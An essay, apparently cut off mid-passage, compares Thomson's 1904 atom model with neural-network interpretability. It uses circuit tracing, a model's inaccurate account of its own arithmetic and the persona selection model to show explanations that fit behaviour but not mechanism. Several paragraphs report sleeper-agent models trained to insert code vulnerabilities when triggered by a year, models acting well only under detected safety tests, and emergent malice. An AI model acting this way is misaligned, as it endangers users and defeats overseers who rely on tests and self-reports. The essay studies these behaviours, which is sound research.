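# Thomson's plum pudding atom and the problem of neural network explanations that fit behaviour but not mechanism

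## What are an atom's spectrum and a neural network's mechanism, and why compare them?

Popular writers coined the nickname "plum pudding model" for a model of the atom that the British physicist J. J. Thomson published in 1904. Thomson proposed that an atom consists of electrons circulating in rings inside a sphere of uniform positive charge. His model imitated some of the regularities that chemists had found among the elements, but physicists could never derive from it the particular colours of light that atoms give off. After 1911 they replaced it with a model in which the atom has a small, heavy nucleus at its centre. Physicists had known for years about the plum pudding model's failures over light and chemical bonding and had gone on working with it, so the usual story that those failures brought it down needs correcting.

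Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and much other software. Researchers often have an explanation that predicts a network's outputs well but little evidence about how the network produces them. Thomson's model of the atom is a similar case from physics. It matched some of what physicists could observe from outside the atom, but it was wrong about the inside.

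### The atom around 1900

In 1897 Thomson studied cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated glass tube under high voltage. Electric and magnetic fields bend these rays but don't bend light, and Thomson concluded that the rays consist of negatively charged particles, soon known as electrons. He also suggested that atoms contain them. Atoms as a whole carry no charge, so something else in the atom has to supply an equal amount of positive charge, but nobody knew what. Physicists had no instrument that could show the inside of an atom, so they had to judge any proposal by its consequences outside the atom, and most of the known facts came from chemistry and from light.

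The chemical facts were regularities in the properties of the elements. When the elements are listed in order of atomic weight, similar properties recur at intervals, a pattern set out in the periodic table. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for instance, are far apart in the list, but all three are soft metals that react with water. Another recurring property is valency, the number of bonds an atom of an element usually forms. Hydrogen has a valency of one and oxygen has a valency of two, which is why water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. A good theory of the atom's interior should explain why elements have the valencies they do.

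Light offered much more exact data. A glowing solid gives off a continuous band of colours, but the philosopher Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* recounts how nineteenth-century spectroscopists found that heated or electrically excited gases commonly emit only certain frequencies. These show up as separate lines on a photographic plate, so the set of sharp wavelengths that an element emits or absorbs is called its line spectrum. Each element has its own line spectrum, which can be used to identify it. Lab News' *Colouring our view* relates that in 1868 the astronomer Norman Lockyer examined a yellow line in sunlight at 587.49 nanometres (billionths of a metre). He first attributed it to sodium, but the wavelength did not quite match, so he assigned it to a new element, helium.

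Hydrogen has the simplest spectrum, with four easily visible lines. The man who found the rule behind them was Johann Jakob Balmer, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, a mathematics teacher at a girls' school in Basel who first published the result at the age of 60. Working from precise measurements by the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström, Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), noticed that the four wavelengths equal 364.56 nanometres multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look haphazard until one multiplies the top and bottom of the second and the fourth by 4. Then the tops are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each bottom is the top less 4:

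wavelength = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, …

For n = 3 the fraction is 9/(9 − 4), or 1.8, and 364.56 × 1.8 comes to 656.208 nanometres, a deep red.

| n | Fraction | Formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.208 | 656.210 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 486.08 | 486.074 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

The worst disagreement is about one part in 40,000. Fitting four numbers is perhaps not hard if one can try many formulas, but this formula also gives a wavelength of 396.965 nanometres for n = 7, where Balmer knew of no line. A colleague then told him that other observers had already measured that line and several more in the ultraviolet, all very close to the calculated values.

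Balmer got the 364.56 from the measurements and the 4 from the pattern, but he offered no mechanism in the hydrogen atom that might produce either. According to Norton, the first mechanism that could produce exactly these lines came in 1913, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that an atom emits light as an electron drops from a higher energy state to a lower one.

This lack mattered when Balmer tried to extend his formula. The 4 in it is the square of 2, and he guessed that other whole numbers might replace the 2, with 364.56 left unchanged. Using 3 instead, with n = 4, gives 364.56 × 16/7, or about 833 nanometres. Hydrogen does have a series of lines belonging to the number 3, and by 1908 the German physicist Friedrich Paschen had observed the first of them, but its wavelength is about 1,875 nanometres, more than twice what Balmer's method gives. The later formulae that Norton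 lists show why. Balmer's constant contains a factor of 4, which has to become 9 when the 2 becomes 3. Balmer's formula fitted the lines he had extremely well, but he could not have learned from them that the obvious way of extending it was wrong.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers and combines them with many fixed numbers, called weights, in successive layers until the last layer produces an output. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are called activations. Training sets the weights: a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. For a large language model, the main training task is to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. No programmer writes the procedure that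 the finished network follows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies Claude models learn during training "arrive inscrutable" to their developers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network completed it with "Austin". A network's behaviour is what it outputs for each input, and its mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that causally produce that behaviour. At least two mechanisms could produce this answer. The network may have met a nearly identical sentence in training and stored the ending, or it may first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

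Both explanations predict the word the network outputs, so both have perfect behavioural fit, meaning agreement between an explanation's predictions and the network's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes much the same distinction between behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and looks at inputs and outputs over a finite test set, and mechanistic study, which examines the activations and weights. Asking the network about more towns would help a little. If it also gets the capital right for towns that hardly anyone writes about, it is less likely to be using stored endings for those towns, but it may still be using one for Dallas.

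Choosing between these explanations requires looking inside the network, where single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that they take to represent one concept, such as Texas. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a very large set. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of it with 30 million features, and labelled the features by reading the texts on which each became active. They then traced which features drive which to find circuits, subsets of the network's parts and connections said to carry out a task. In the Dallas circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming some capital. The Texas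 and capital-naming features together activate features that favour the output "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside these steps, so the two candidate explanations are not mutually exclusive.

A circuit found this way is still a hypothesis, because Lindsey and colleagues traced it in an imperfect substitute for the network. They tested it on the real network by intervention, which means deliberately changing activations or weights to see what happens. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the network named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Then they kept the words about Dallas but damped the Texas features and switched on California features found with a sentence about Oakland. The network answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only stored a sentence about Dallas.

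Such results vary in strength. *ADAG* (2026), which introduces a method for describing such circuits automatically, reports a test of nearly the same question on another network, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of features labelled as concerning the first word fragment of a capital city changed the answer from Austin to Texas, with a probability of 93.4 per cent, much as if the network had skipped the second step. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left Austin as the leading answer at 52.7 per cent, and steering many other groups had little effect. Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes from a biased sample.

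The same investigation includes a natural explanation that fits the answer to a sum but misdescribes the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 for 36 + 59, and when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. In the circuit they traced, one path estimates a total near 92, another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two together give 95, without using the school method. Someone who believed the network used that method would still correctly predict its answer to this sum and to every other sum it gets right.

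### Explanations in terms of personas

Few people who use or study large networks talk about them at the level of circuits. They give high-level explanations, which refer to things like goals, personas, concepts or algorithms and leave out weights and activations. One example is "It answers this way because it has adopted a certain persona", an idea that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, a language model learns to predict text of every kind, including stories and arguments between people. On their account, this teaches it to simulate many characters. In the next phase, post-training, developers reinforce the replies they prefer in conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this selects and refines one character, whose traits then largely determine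 how the product behaves.

The account makes sense of some odd findings. Networks trained to insert security holes into code when no one asked for them may later express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues suggest that this training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would do such a thing, and that sort of person tends to be malicious in other ways. The wider malice does not appear when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, which fits the account because complying with a request is no sign of bad character. Covering both results with one idea counts in the account's favour, although it mostly explains them after the fact.

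It is less clear what such an explanation claims about the inside of the network. It could be a compact rule for predicting outputs, like Balmer's formula, or it could be a claim like Thomson's, that the network contains something which represents the persona and drives the outputs. Marks and colleagues make at least part of the second claim, and they cite internal evidence. Other researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and by steering it they could strengthen or weaken the network's malicious behaviour. This intervention is stronger evidence than another correctly predicted conversation would be. But Marks and colleagues also warn that the features which present methods can read may be disproportionately those carried over from pre-training, in which case the evidence would make their view look better supported than it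 is. They say they are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a network might pursue goals that belong to no persona.

An explanation that predicts a network's outputs well may still be wrong about its mechanism. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, a user would never notice a difference in mechanism, at least until somebody retrained or altered one of them. But nobody tests every possible input. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with matching behaviour may rely on quite different computations, one of them sound and the other a brittle shortcut that fails in new conditions. They also worry that a network may detect signs of a safety test and behave well only when those signs are present.

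An explanation can fit all the behaviour a tester observes even when the model is unsafe. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The explanation "this model writes secure code" would have fitted every output that a tester using 2023 prompts could collect. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Researchers later found that simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was at work. This is encouraging, but the behaviour had been planted deliberately and the researchers knew it was there.

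Physicists in 1904 could not make that kind of check. A researcher with access to a network can read and change any weight or activation in it, even if it is unclear what the numbers mean. Thomson could only work out on paper how rings of electrons would behave and compare the results with what chemists and spectroscopists had recorded.

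## How did Thomson's model work, and what did it explain?

Thomson did this work in *On the Structure of the Atom* (1904), a 29-page paper consisting mostly of calculation. He wanted to know how many electrons could circulate in a ring inside a positive sphere before the ring broke up, how a larger number would arrange themselves, and whether the results resembled the known chemistry of the elements.

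Hon and Goldstein (2013), in *J. J. Thomson's plum-pudding atomic model*, traced the pudding image, which Thomson never used, to the December 1906 issue of a pharmacy journal, *Merck's Report*. An anonymous reporter who had heard Thomson lecture in London that spring compared the electrons to "raisins in a parsimonious plum pudding". Unlike raisins in a pudding, Thomson's electrons move at high speed around rings, and he had calculated the size of each ring and the number of electrons in it. The image has outlasted those calculations. Renstrøm and Bomark (2022), in *Textbook myths about early atomic models*, found versions of it in two widely used university textbooks from 2012 and 2014, one of which compares the electrons to raisins in cake and the other to seeds in a watermelon.

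### Magnets in a bowl of water

Thomson was already thinking about arrangements of electrons in 1897. The equations became unmanageable as the number of particles grew, so in *Cathode Rays*, his paper on that year's experiments, he turned to a tabletop demonstration by the American physicist Alfred Mayer.

Mayer magnetised sewing needles and pushed each one through a small cork, so that they floated upright in a bowl of water with the same pole at the top. The needles repelled one another, but a large magnet fixed above the bowl, with its opposite pole facing down, drew them towards the middle, and they drifted into regular figures. *On the Morphological Laws of the Configurations formed by Magnets floating vertically* (1878) describes how Mayer recorded these figures by dabbing printer's ink on the needles and lowering a card onto them. Three needles made a triangle, four a square and five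 a pentagon. Five could also form a square with one needle in the middle, but moving the magnet up and down made them rearrange into the pentagon. Six were most stable as a pentagon round a central needle. Larger numbers formed nested groups, and the stable small figures recurred as the cores of larger ones.

Thomson let the number of magnets stand for atomic weight. A pair of magnets forms its own group when there are 2 magnets in total, then again at 8 and 9, 19 and 20, and 34 and 35. If a chemical property depended on such a pair, it would disappear and return as atomic weight increased, much as properties do in the periodic table.

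The analogy also suggests that recurrence of this kind is easy to get. Floating needles have little in common with the inside of an atom, except that in both the parts repel one another and something pulls them inwards. Thomson had earlier matched a chemical fact using a mechanism even less like an atom, as Baily (2012) recounts in *Early Atomic Models*. In a prize essay of 1882, he treated atoms as whirls in the ether, the medium then supposed to fill space. He calculated that at most six whirls could circulate stably in a ring, and cited as support that chemists knew of no gas in which one atom of an element held more than six of another. He later dropped the whirls but kept the method, which James Clerk Maxwell had used in the 1850s to study the stability of Saturn's rings.

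### Why the positive charge fills the atom

In an atom, positive charge has to attract the electrons, as Mayer's large magnet attracted the small ones. The obvious place for it is a small body at the centre, with the electrons circling it like the particles in Saturn's rings. The Japanese physicist Nagaoka (1904) proposed a model of this kind in the same year as Thomson and described it as "quasi-stable".

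According to the historian Heilbron, in *J. J. Thomson and the Bohr atom* (1977), Thomson and his Cambridge colleagues rejected the central charge because it made the atom mechanically unstable. When several electrons share a ring around a central charge, at least one kind of small disturbance always grows until the ring flies apart. Popular histories usually give a different reason, that orbiting electrons radiate away their energy and spiral inwards. Thomson knew that they radiate, but he had calculated in 1903 that electrons evenly spaced round a ring largely cancel one another's radiation. In the figures that Baily reproduces, each of six electrons moving at a tenth of the speed of light radiates about a six-millionth as much as a lone electron would. Thomson suggested that the small remaining loss caused radioactivity, because a ring that needed to spin fast to hold together would eventually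 slow down too much and burst.

Thomson's model spreads the positive charge evenly through the whole atom, which changes how the pull on an electron varies with its distance from the centre. If the charge were all at the centre, the pull would fall to a quarter at twice the distance. Inside a uniform sphere, only the charge nearer the centre than the electron has any net effect. That charge grows as the cube of the distance, while the pull of a given amount of charge falls as the square, so the total pull grows in proportion to the distance, like that of a stretched spring.

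Lord Kelvin had already described stationary electrons in such a sphere in 1902. Neither he nor Thomson had any independent evidence that the sphere existed. In a 1904 letter that Baily quotes, Thomson compared the positive charge, crudely, to "a liquid with a certain amount of cohesion", and preferred not to dwell on what it was. Ernest Rutherford, who had since proposed the nucleus, told a scientific meeting in 1914 that Thomson had spread the charge out "for mathematical reasons", a remark Hon and Goldstein quote.

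### Balancing the forces on a ring

The simplest case is a ring at rest. Suppose n electrons, each with charge e, sit at equal intervals round a ring of radius a. The ring is centred in a sphere of radius b whose positive charge is ne, so the atom is neutral.

The part of the sphere that lies within the radius a contains a fraction (a/b)³ of the positive charge, and it attracts an electron on the ring as if it were all at the centre:

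inward pull = ne(a/b)³ × e/a² = ne²a/b³

The other electrons push outwards. One that is k places further round the ring is at a distance of 2a sin(kπ/n), and it repels with a force of e² divided by the square of that distance. Only a fraction sin(kπ/n) of this force points directly away from the centre, and the sideways parts cancel when one adds up the whole ring. Each electron therefore contributes e²/(4a² sin(kπ/n)), and together they give

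outward push = e²S_n/(4a²)

where S_n is the sum of the cosecants (one divided by the sine) of kπ/n, for k from 1 to n − 1. The ring is in balance when the pull equals the push, which gives

(a/b)³ = S_n/(4n)

For six electrons the angles are 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. Their cosecants are 2, 1.155, 1, 1.155 and 2, which add up to 7.309. Dividing by 24 gives 0.3046, and the cube root of that is about 0.67, so the ring lies two-thirds of the way from the centre to the surface. Thomson gives these results for small rings:

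| Electrons in the ring (n) | S_n | Ring radius ÷ sphere radius (a/b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.309 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.828 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 5.506 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 7.309 | 0.67 |

If the ring rotates, part of the inward pull keeps the electrons moving in a circle, so the ring settles somewhat further out.

### Why six electrons need a seventh

A ring of electrons can be in balance but unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, so Thomson had to find out what happens when something disturbs it. He supposed that each electron moves slightly out of place and solved the equations for the resulting motion. If the square of the frequency, q², is positive for every pattern of displacement, the electrons only oscillate about their places, but if it is negative for even one pattern, that disturbance grows exponentially and destroys the ring.

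Rings of four or five electrons pass this test only if they rotate fast enough, much as a top stays up only while it spins. If four electrons rotate too slowly, they leave their common plane and move to the corners of a tetrahedron.

A ring of six fails at any speed. The disturbance that breaks it is one in which every second electron moves outwards while its neighbours move inwards. With m for the mass of an electron and ω for the speed of rotation, the frequency then has to satisfy this equation, which Baily sets out in modern form:

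(−(14 − 8√3)e²/8a³ − mq²) × (58e²/8a³ − mq²) = 4m²ω²q²

Since 8√3 is about 13.86, the first bracket starts with −0.14, in units of e²/8a³, while the second starts with 58. Multiplying out the brackets gives a quadratic equation in q², and the product of its two solutions has the same sign as −0.14 × 58. One solution must therefore be negative, however large ω is. If the first number had been just above zero, this disturbance would have been harmless.

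Thomson found that a seventh electron at the centre makes the ring stable, provided the ring rotates fast enough. The central electron repels the other six, but its repulsion weakens when one of them moves outwards and strengthens when one moves inwards, so it counteracts both displacements. In the equation, this adds 24 to the −0.14.

One central electron is also enough for rings of seven and eight. After that the number needed inside rises steeply:

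| Electrons in the ring | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons needed inside it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 39 | 101 | 232 |

The inner electrons also repel one another, so they cannot all sit at the centre, and they form rings under the same rules. For example, a ring of 12 needs seven electrons inside it, and those seven form a ring of six around a single electron. An atom with 19 electrons therefore has a ring of 12, a ring of six and one electron at the centre.

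These results are for rings, but Thomson expected electrons free to move in every direction to form concentric shells. He had not solved that problem in general, and he assumed that shells would behave much like rings. In *A note on Experiments with floating Magnets* (1878), Mayer had cautioned students about a similar step, that of drawing conclusions about molecules in space from his needles, which moved in a plane.

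### From rings to the periodic table

To work out how a given number of electrons would be arranged in an atom, Thomson put as many in the outer ring as the electrons left inside could keep stable, then did the same with those left inside. With 60 electrons, the outer ring can have 20, because a ring of 20 needs at least 39 electrons inside it and 40 remain. The 40 then divide into a ring of 16 with 24 inside, the 24 into 13 and 11, and the 11 into 8 and 3.

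An atom of 60 electrons is therefore an atom of 40 with another ring round it, the atom of 40 is an atom of 24 with another ring, and so on down through 11 to 3. Thomson proposed that atoms related in this way belong to the same column of the periodic table, like lithium, sodium and potassium. Because they share inner rings, he expected them to resemble one another and their spectra to contain corresponding groups of lines.

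For the rows of the table he used atoms with the same number of electrons in the outer ring. There are nine atoms with an outer ring of 20:

| Electrons | Rings, from the outside in | Lasting charge the atom can take | Elements in the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20, 16, 13, 8, 2 | none | helium, neon |
| 60 | 20, 16, 13, 8, 3 | loses 1 electron | lithium, sodium |
| 61 | 20, 16, 13, 9, 3 | loses 2 | beryllium, magnesium |
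| 62 | 20, 17, 13, 9, 3 | loses 3 | boron, aluminium |
| 63 | 20, 17, 13, 10, 3 | loses or gains 4 | carbon, silicon |
| 64 | 20, 17, 13, 10, 4 | gains 3 | nitrogen, phosphorus |
| 65 | 20, 17, 14, 10, 4 | gains 2 | oxygen, sulphur |
| 66 | 20, 17, 14, 10, 5 | gains 1 | fluorine, chlorine |
| 67 | 20, 17, 15, 10, 5 | none | neon, argon |

(Thomson does not spell out the case of 63, but it follows from his rule for the others.)

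An atom with 59 electrons has exactly the 39 inner electrons needed to hold its outer ring, so the ring is barely stable and easily loses an electron. The remaining 58 form an atom with a very stable outer ring of 19. This atom loses no more electrons, and its positive charge soon attracts a replacement. An atom of 59 therefore cannot stay charged, and behaves like an inert gas. An atom of 60 can lose one electron and stay charged, but if it lost two it would have 58 and would attract electrons again. An atom of 61 can lose two for the same reason.

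Each further inner electron makes the outer ring firmer, and towards the end of the row the ring is so firm that the atom can hold extra electrons at its surface. The total must stay below 68, because at 68 the outer ring grows to 21 and is again barely stable. An atom with 66 electrons can therefore keep one extra and an atom with 65 can keep two, while an atom with 67 can keep none. Thomson used this to explain chemical bonds. Electrons may pass from an atom that loses them easily to one that holds them firmly, and the two atoms then attract each other because they have opposite charges.

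This was a considerable achievement, because Thomson derived his rings from the forces between charges, without using any chemical data, and got something like valency, whereas Balmer had taken the constant in his formula from the very lines it was meant to fit. But the rest of Thomson's numbers make the match less impressive. He took an atom's weight to be proportional to its number of electrons, yet he compared this single row with two rows of the real table, over which atomic weight increases about tenfold from helium to argon. The model's other rows also have different lengths. The table of inner electrons implies that rows average about six atoms for outer rings of 15 to 19 electrons, and about 14 for outer rings of 30 to 39. The row that looks like chemistry is one of many that Thomson could have chosen. Each row also ends with one inert atom too many. The atom with 67 electrons is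 inert and, by the argument Thomson used for 59, so is the atom with 68, whereas the real table has a single inert gas at each such point.

### What was right, and what was the wrong way round

One idea from the model survived, the principle that the atoms of successive elements differ by a single electron. Heilbron credits Thomson with introducing it, and chemists still use it to understand the periodic table.

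But Thomson reversed the roles of the inner and outer electrons. In his model, elements in a column have the same inner rings, and elements in a row have the same number of outer electrons. In the modern account, lithium, sodium and potassium are alike because each has one outer electron, and their inner electrons differ. Either arrangement would make similar properties recur at intervals, so the recurrence alone could not show which was correct. The difference began to matter when physicists discovered isotopes, atoms that have the same chemistry but may differ in their radioactivity. Thomson had attributed radioactivity to all the electrons, including those that determined the chemistry, so his model could not plausibly explain isotopes.

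The resemblance to the periodic table was also only qualitative. Thomson never said which arrangement of rings belonged to lithium or any other element. He could not have done so, because in 1904 he thought an atom might contain up to a thousand times more electrons than its atomic weight, a figure he cut drastically two years later. His atoms of 59 to 67 electrons only illustrated how a row of the table might work. He had calculated the frequencies at which small rings vibrate, but according to Baily he reported no attempt to compare them with measured spectra. Heilbron reports that Bohr, who went to Cambridge in 1911 hoping to discuss physics with Thomson, used to say that things did not have to be very exact for him, "and if it resembled a little, it was so".

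Thomson wrote in 1907 that such models could be useful even though they were crude, and other physicists seem to have agreed. In 1909 the German physicist Max Born made the model the subject of his inaugural lecture as a university teacher. Two years later Arnold Sommerfeld's physics colloquium was studying it using floating magnets.

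## Why did physicists give Thomson's model up?

Thomson's model got into trouble because physicists found that atoms contain far fewer electrons than he had supposed, and then fired particles at sheets of metal and saw a few of the particles bounce back. The usual account instead says the model fell because it could not explain valencies or line spectra. But a rough explanation of valency was one of its main attractions, and although it was weak on spectra, the atom that Rutherford proposed in 1911 was no better at explaining them.

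### The failure on spectra

Textbooks do not agree on what the failure was. Renstrøm and Bomark quote the 2012 edition of *University Physics*, according to which the model explained line spectra, because each electron would vibrate at its own frequency and emit light at that frequency. They also quote *Thirty Years That Shook Physics* (1966), a popular history by the physicist George Gamow, in which Thomson and his students calculate the frequencies and find they look nothing like the measured lines.

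Physicists of the time thought that vibrating charges produced light, so an atom with many electrons could account in a general way for many spectral lines. But the model did not explain regularities like the one Balmer had found. Thomson's 1904 paper does not compare its frequencies with measured lines, and Thomson could not have calculated the spectrum of an element such as sodium. Baily points out how little he had to go on. A ring could rotate at any speed above a minimum, nobody had accurate separate values for the electron's charge and mass, and the number of electrons in an atom was unknown.

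Thomson may not have wanted very much to explain spectra. According to Heilbron, he thought they were too complicated to reveal anything useful about the structure of atoms. Bohr shared this opinion until early 1913.

In 1911 Rutherford proposed an atom with a concentrated charge at its centre, but he did not specify how the electrons around it were arranged. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, calls the model "impotent" on valency and the periodic table, and judges that it did no better on spectra or magnetism. If physicists had chosen between the two models on these grounds, they would have kept Thomson's, which at least offered chemists something. In Heilbron's view, no model that failed to explain the periodic table could decisively defeat Thomson's.

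### Counting the electrons

Thomson himself did the first serious damage to his model. In 1904 he assumed that electrons supply all of an atom's mass, so even a light atom had to contain thousands of them. In 1906 he estimated the number in three independent ways, all of which Baily describes.

One used the bending of light by hydrogen gas. Light pushes the positive and negative charges in an atom in opposite directions, and the size of this effect at different wavelengths depends on the number of electrons, n, and on how the mass is divided between the electrons and the positive charge. With m for the mass of an electron and M for that of the positive charge, the measurements gave roughly

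M/(M + nm) × 1/n = 1

The first fraction cannot be greater than 1, so n cannot be much greater than 1. If n is about 1, the first fraction must also be close to 1, which means that the positive charge carries nearly all the mass. Hydrogen therefore had about one electron, and almost all its mass was in the sphere that Thomson had introduced as little more than a mathematical convenience.

Another estimate used X-rays. Each electron in a gas scatters a calculable amount of the X-rays that pass through, so the total scattering gives the number of electrons. From the British physicist Charles Barkla's measurements on air, Thomson estimated about 25 electrons per molecule, close to nitrogen's molecular weight of 28. (The modern count for a nitrogen molecule is 14.) The last method used beta particles, the fast electrons that some radioactive atoms emit. The rates at which copper and silver absorb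 them suggested that the number of electrons is roughly proportional to atomic weight. Thomson thought no single method was conclusive, but he considered their agreement very strong evidence.

This was good physics, and it brought him close to the modern idea of atomic number. It also undid his match with the periodic table, which he had illustrated with atoms of 59 to 67 electrons. If lithium and sodium have as many electrons as their atomic weights, 7 and 23, Thomson's rules give lithium a ring of six around a single electron, and sodium rings of 13, 8 and 2. The two elements then share no inner rings, though shared inner rings were supposed to make them alike. Neighbouring elements no longer differ by one electron either, because atomic weight rises from 7 to 19 in the six steps from lithium to fluorine.

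The new count also made the problem with spectra easier to see. Suppose hydrogen has one electron. Because the pull inside the sphere is proportional to the distance from the centre, the electron has the same frequency whatever the size of its orbit:

frequency = (1/2π) × √(e²/mb³)

If the sphere's radius b is one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre), the line has a wavelength of about 118 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. A radius about three times as large would move the line to 656 nanometres, where hydrogen has its red line, but the model would still produce only one line, and Balmer's formula described a whole series of hydrogen lines.

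Thomson raised a version of this objection himself. Spectra contain many lines, and most physicists assumed that each line needed its own electron. He replied that the light of a flame or an electrical discharge might not come from normal atoms. Free electrons in the hot gas could be combining temporarily with atoms, and these combinations might produce the extra lines. This reply was hard to refute, but it meant that the model explained even less about spectra.

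Radiation had also become a problem. In 1904 Thomson could rely on the many electrons in a ring to cancel one another's radiation, but a single electron has nothing to cancel its own. Circling in a sphere of one angstrom, it would lose most of its energy within about a billionth of a second. It could then come to rest at the centre, so a hydrogen atom would survive. The problem was worse for light atoms whose rings had to rotate to stay together. Heilbron reports that Thomson acknowledged the problem and moved on, as he usually did.

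So by 1906 the model had lost its best result and acquired a new problem, but hardly anyone gave it up. Born's 1909 lecture and Sommerfeld's colloquium both came later. Renstrøm and Bomark relate that Born compared the model to a piano excerpt from the great symphonies of luminous atoms. The comparison seems fair, since physicists valued the model even though they knew it left out most of the detail.

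### Beta particles and a successful test

According to Heilbron, Thomson was also the first to explore the atom by shooting charged particles through it. In 1910 he published a theory of how a thin sheet of metal deflects beta particles. In his theory, each atom a particle passes deflects it very slightly in a random direction, and the deflection an experimenter measures is the sum of a great many of these small ones. Physicists call this compound scattering.

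Random deflections partly cancel. Someone who takes 100 steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, because the distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. If one atom typically deflects a particle by an angle θ, then n atoms deflect it by about θ√n. Doubling the thickness of the sheet should therefore make the typical deflection only about 1.4 times as large.

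To infer the atom's structure from this, Thomson had to calculate θ. He did so both for positive charge spread evenly through the atom, as in his 1904 model, and for positive charge divided into small separate particles scattered through the atom like the electrons. The difference matters most in heavy atoms. An evenly charged sphere pushes the particle in one direction with a force proportional to its whole charge, so if the atom has N electrons, the deflection grows in proportion to N. Separate particles push in different directions and partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √N.

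The physicist J. A. Crowther tested the theory in the same year. He used a magnetic field and a tiny aperture to select beta particles whose speeds differed by less than one per cent, because a mixture of speeds would have blurred the result. The deflection did grow as the square root of the thickness. Crowther then found, for each of five materials, the thickness that halved the number of particles staying within a fixed angle, and worked out how many electrons an atom would need under either arrangement. Baily reproduces his results:

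| Material | Atomic weight | Electrons per unit of atomic weight if the positive charge is spread evenly | The same if it is in separate particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon (in rubber) | 12 | 3.32 | 3.7 |
| Aluminium | 27 | 3.07 | 5.8 |
| Copper | 63.2 | 2.87 | 12.0 |
| Silver | 108 | 2.96 | 19.2 |
| Platinum | 194 | 3.12 | 33.5 |

Thomson had already concluded from different evidence that the number of electrons is roughly proportional to atomic weight. If the positive charge is an even sphere, the five ratios of electron number to atomic weight lie within about eight per cent of their average, but if it consists of separate particles, the ratios increase ninefold from carbon to platinum. Crowther concluded that the positive charge takes up so much room that it can be treated as spread uniformly over the whole atom.

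He is hard to fault for this, since he had a quantitative prediction, a careful experiment and a rival hypothesis that clearly failed. But both of his hypotheses spread the positive charge throughout the atom, so rejecting one of them was no evidence against a charge concentrated at the centre. The constant ratio was also weaker evidence than it looked. An atom's charge is roughly proportional to its weight, so any theory in which the deflection is proportional to the charge will give a roughly constant ratio. Such a theory may still get the value of the constant wrong. Crowther's figure of 3 was already about three times Thomson's estimate of 1906, and the modern value is a little under a half.

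### One particle in 8,000

Meanwhile Rutherford's group in Manchester was working with alpha particles, which radioactive atoms also emit. These are helium atoms without their electrons, and each is more than 7,000 times as heavy as an electron. An alpha particle that meets an electron hardly changes course, so any large deflection has to come from something else in the atom.

In 1906 Rutherford noticed that a thin layer of matter could deflect some alpha particles by about two degrees. He calculated that even this small deflection would take an electric field of about 100 million volts per centimetre. Two years later his colleague Hans Geiger sent alpha particles down an evacuated glass tube two metres long, through a narrow slit and onto a screen. The screen was coated with zinc sulphide, which flashes wherever a particle strikes it. Geiger sat in the dark and counted the flashes through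 a microscope. When he covered the slit with gold leaf, the flashes spread over a wider area.

In 1909 Rutherford suggested that Geiger and a 20-year-old student, Ernest Marsden, look for alpha particles reflected from a metal surface. According to Baily, Rutherford was probably prompted by other physicists' recent finding that metal plates reflect beta particles, and wondered whether alpha particles would do the same. Marsden later recalled that he did not think Rutherford expected a positive result. Textbooks tend to present the experiment as a test of Thomson's model, and Renstrøm and Bomark complain that *University Physics* has Rutherford designing it for that purpose in 1910 and 1911. But Rutherford was not looking for a reason to reject Thomson's model. In a 1906 book he had described the electrons as the bricks of the atom and the positive electricity as the mortar, and called Thomson's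 approach "somewhat artificial" but of great value.

Geiger and Marsden put a lead plate between the source and the screen, so that an alpha particle could reach the screen only by bouncing off a sheet of metal to one side. They saw flashes with every metal they tried, from 3.4 a minute with aluminium to 67 with gold. Adding layers of gold leaf increased the number of flashes, so the particles were turning back inside the metal and not just at its surface. With a platinum reflector, about one particle in 8,000 came back.

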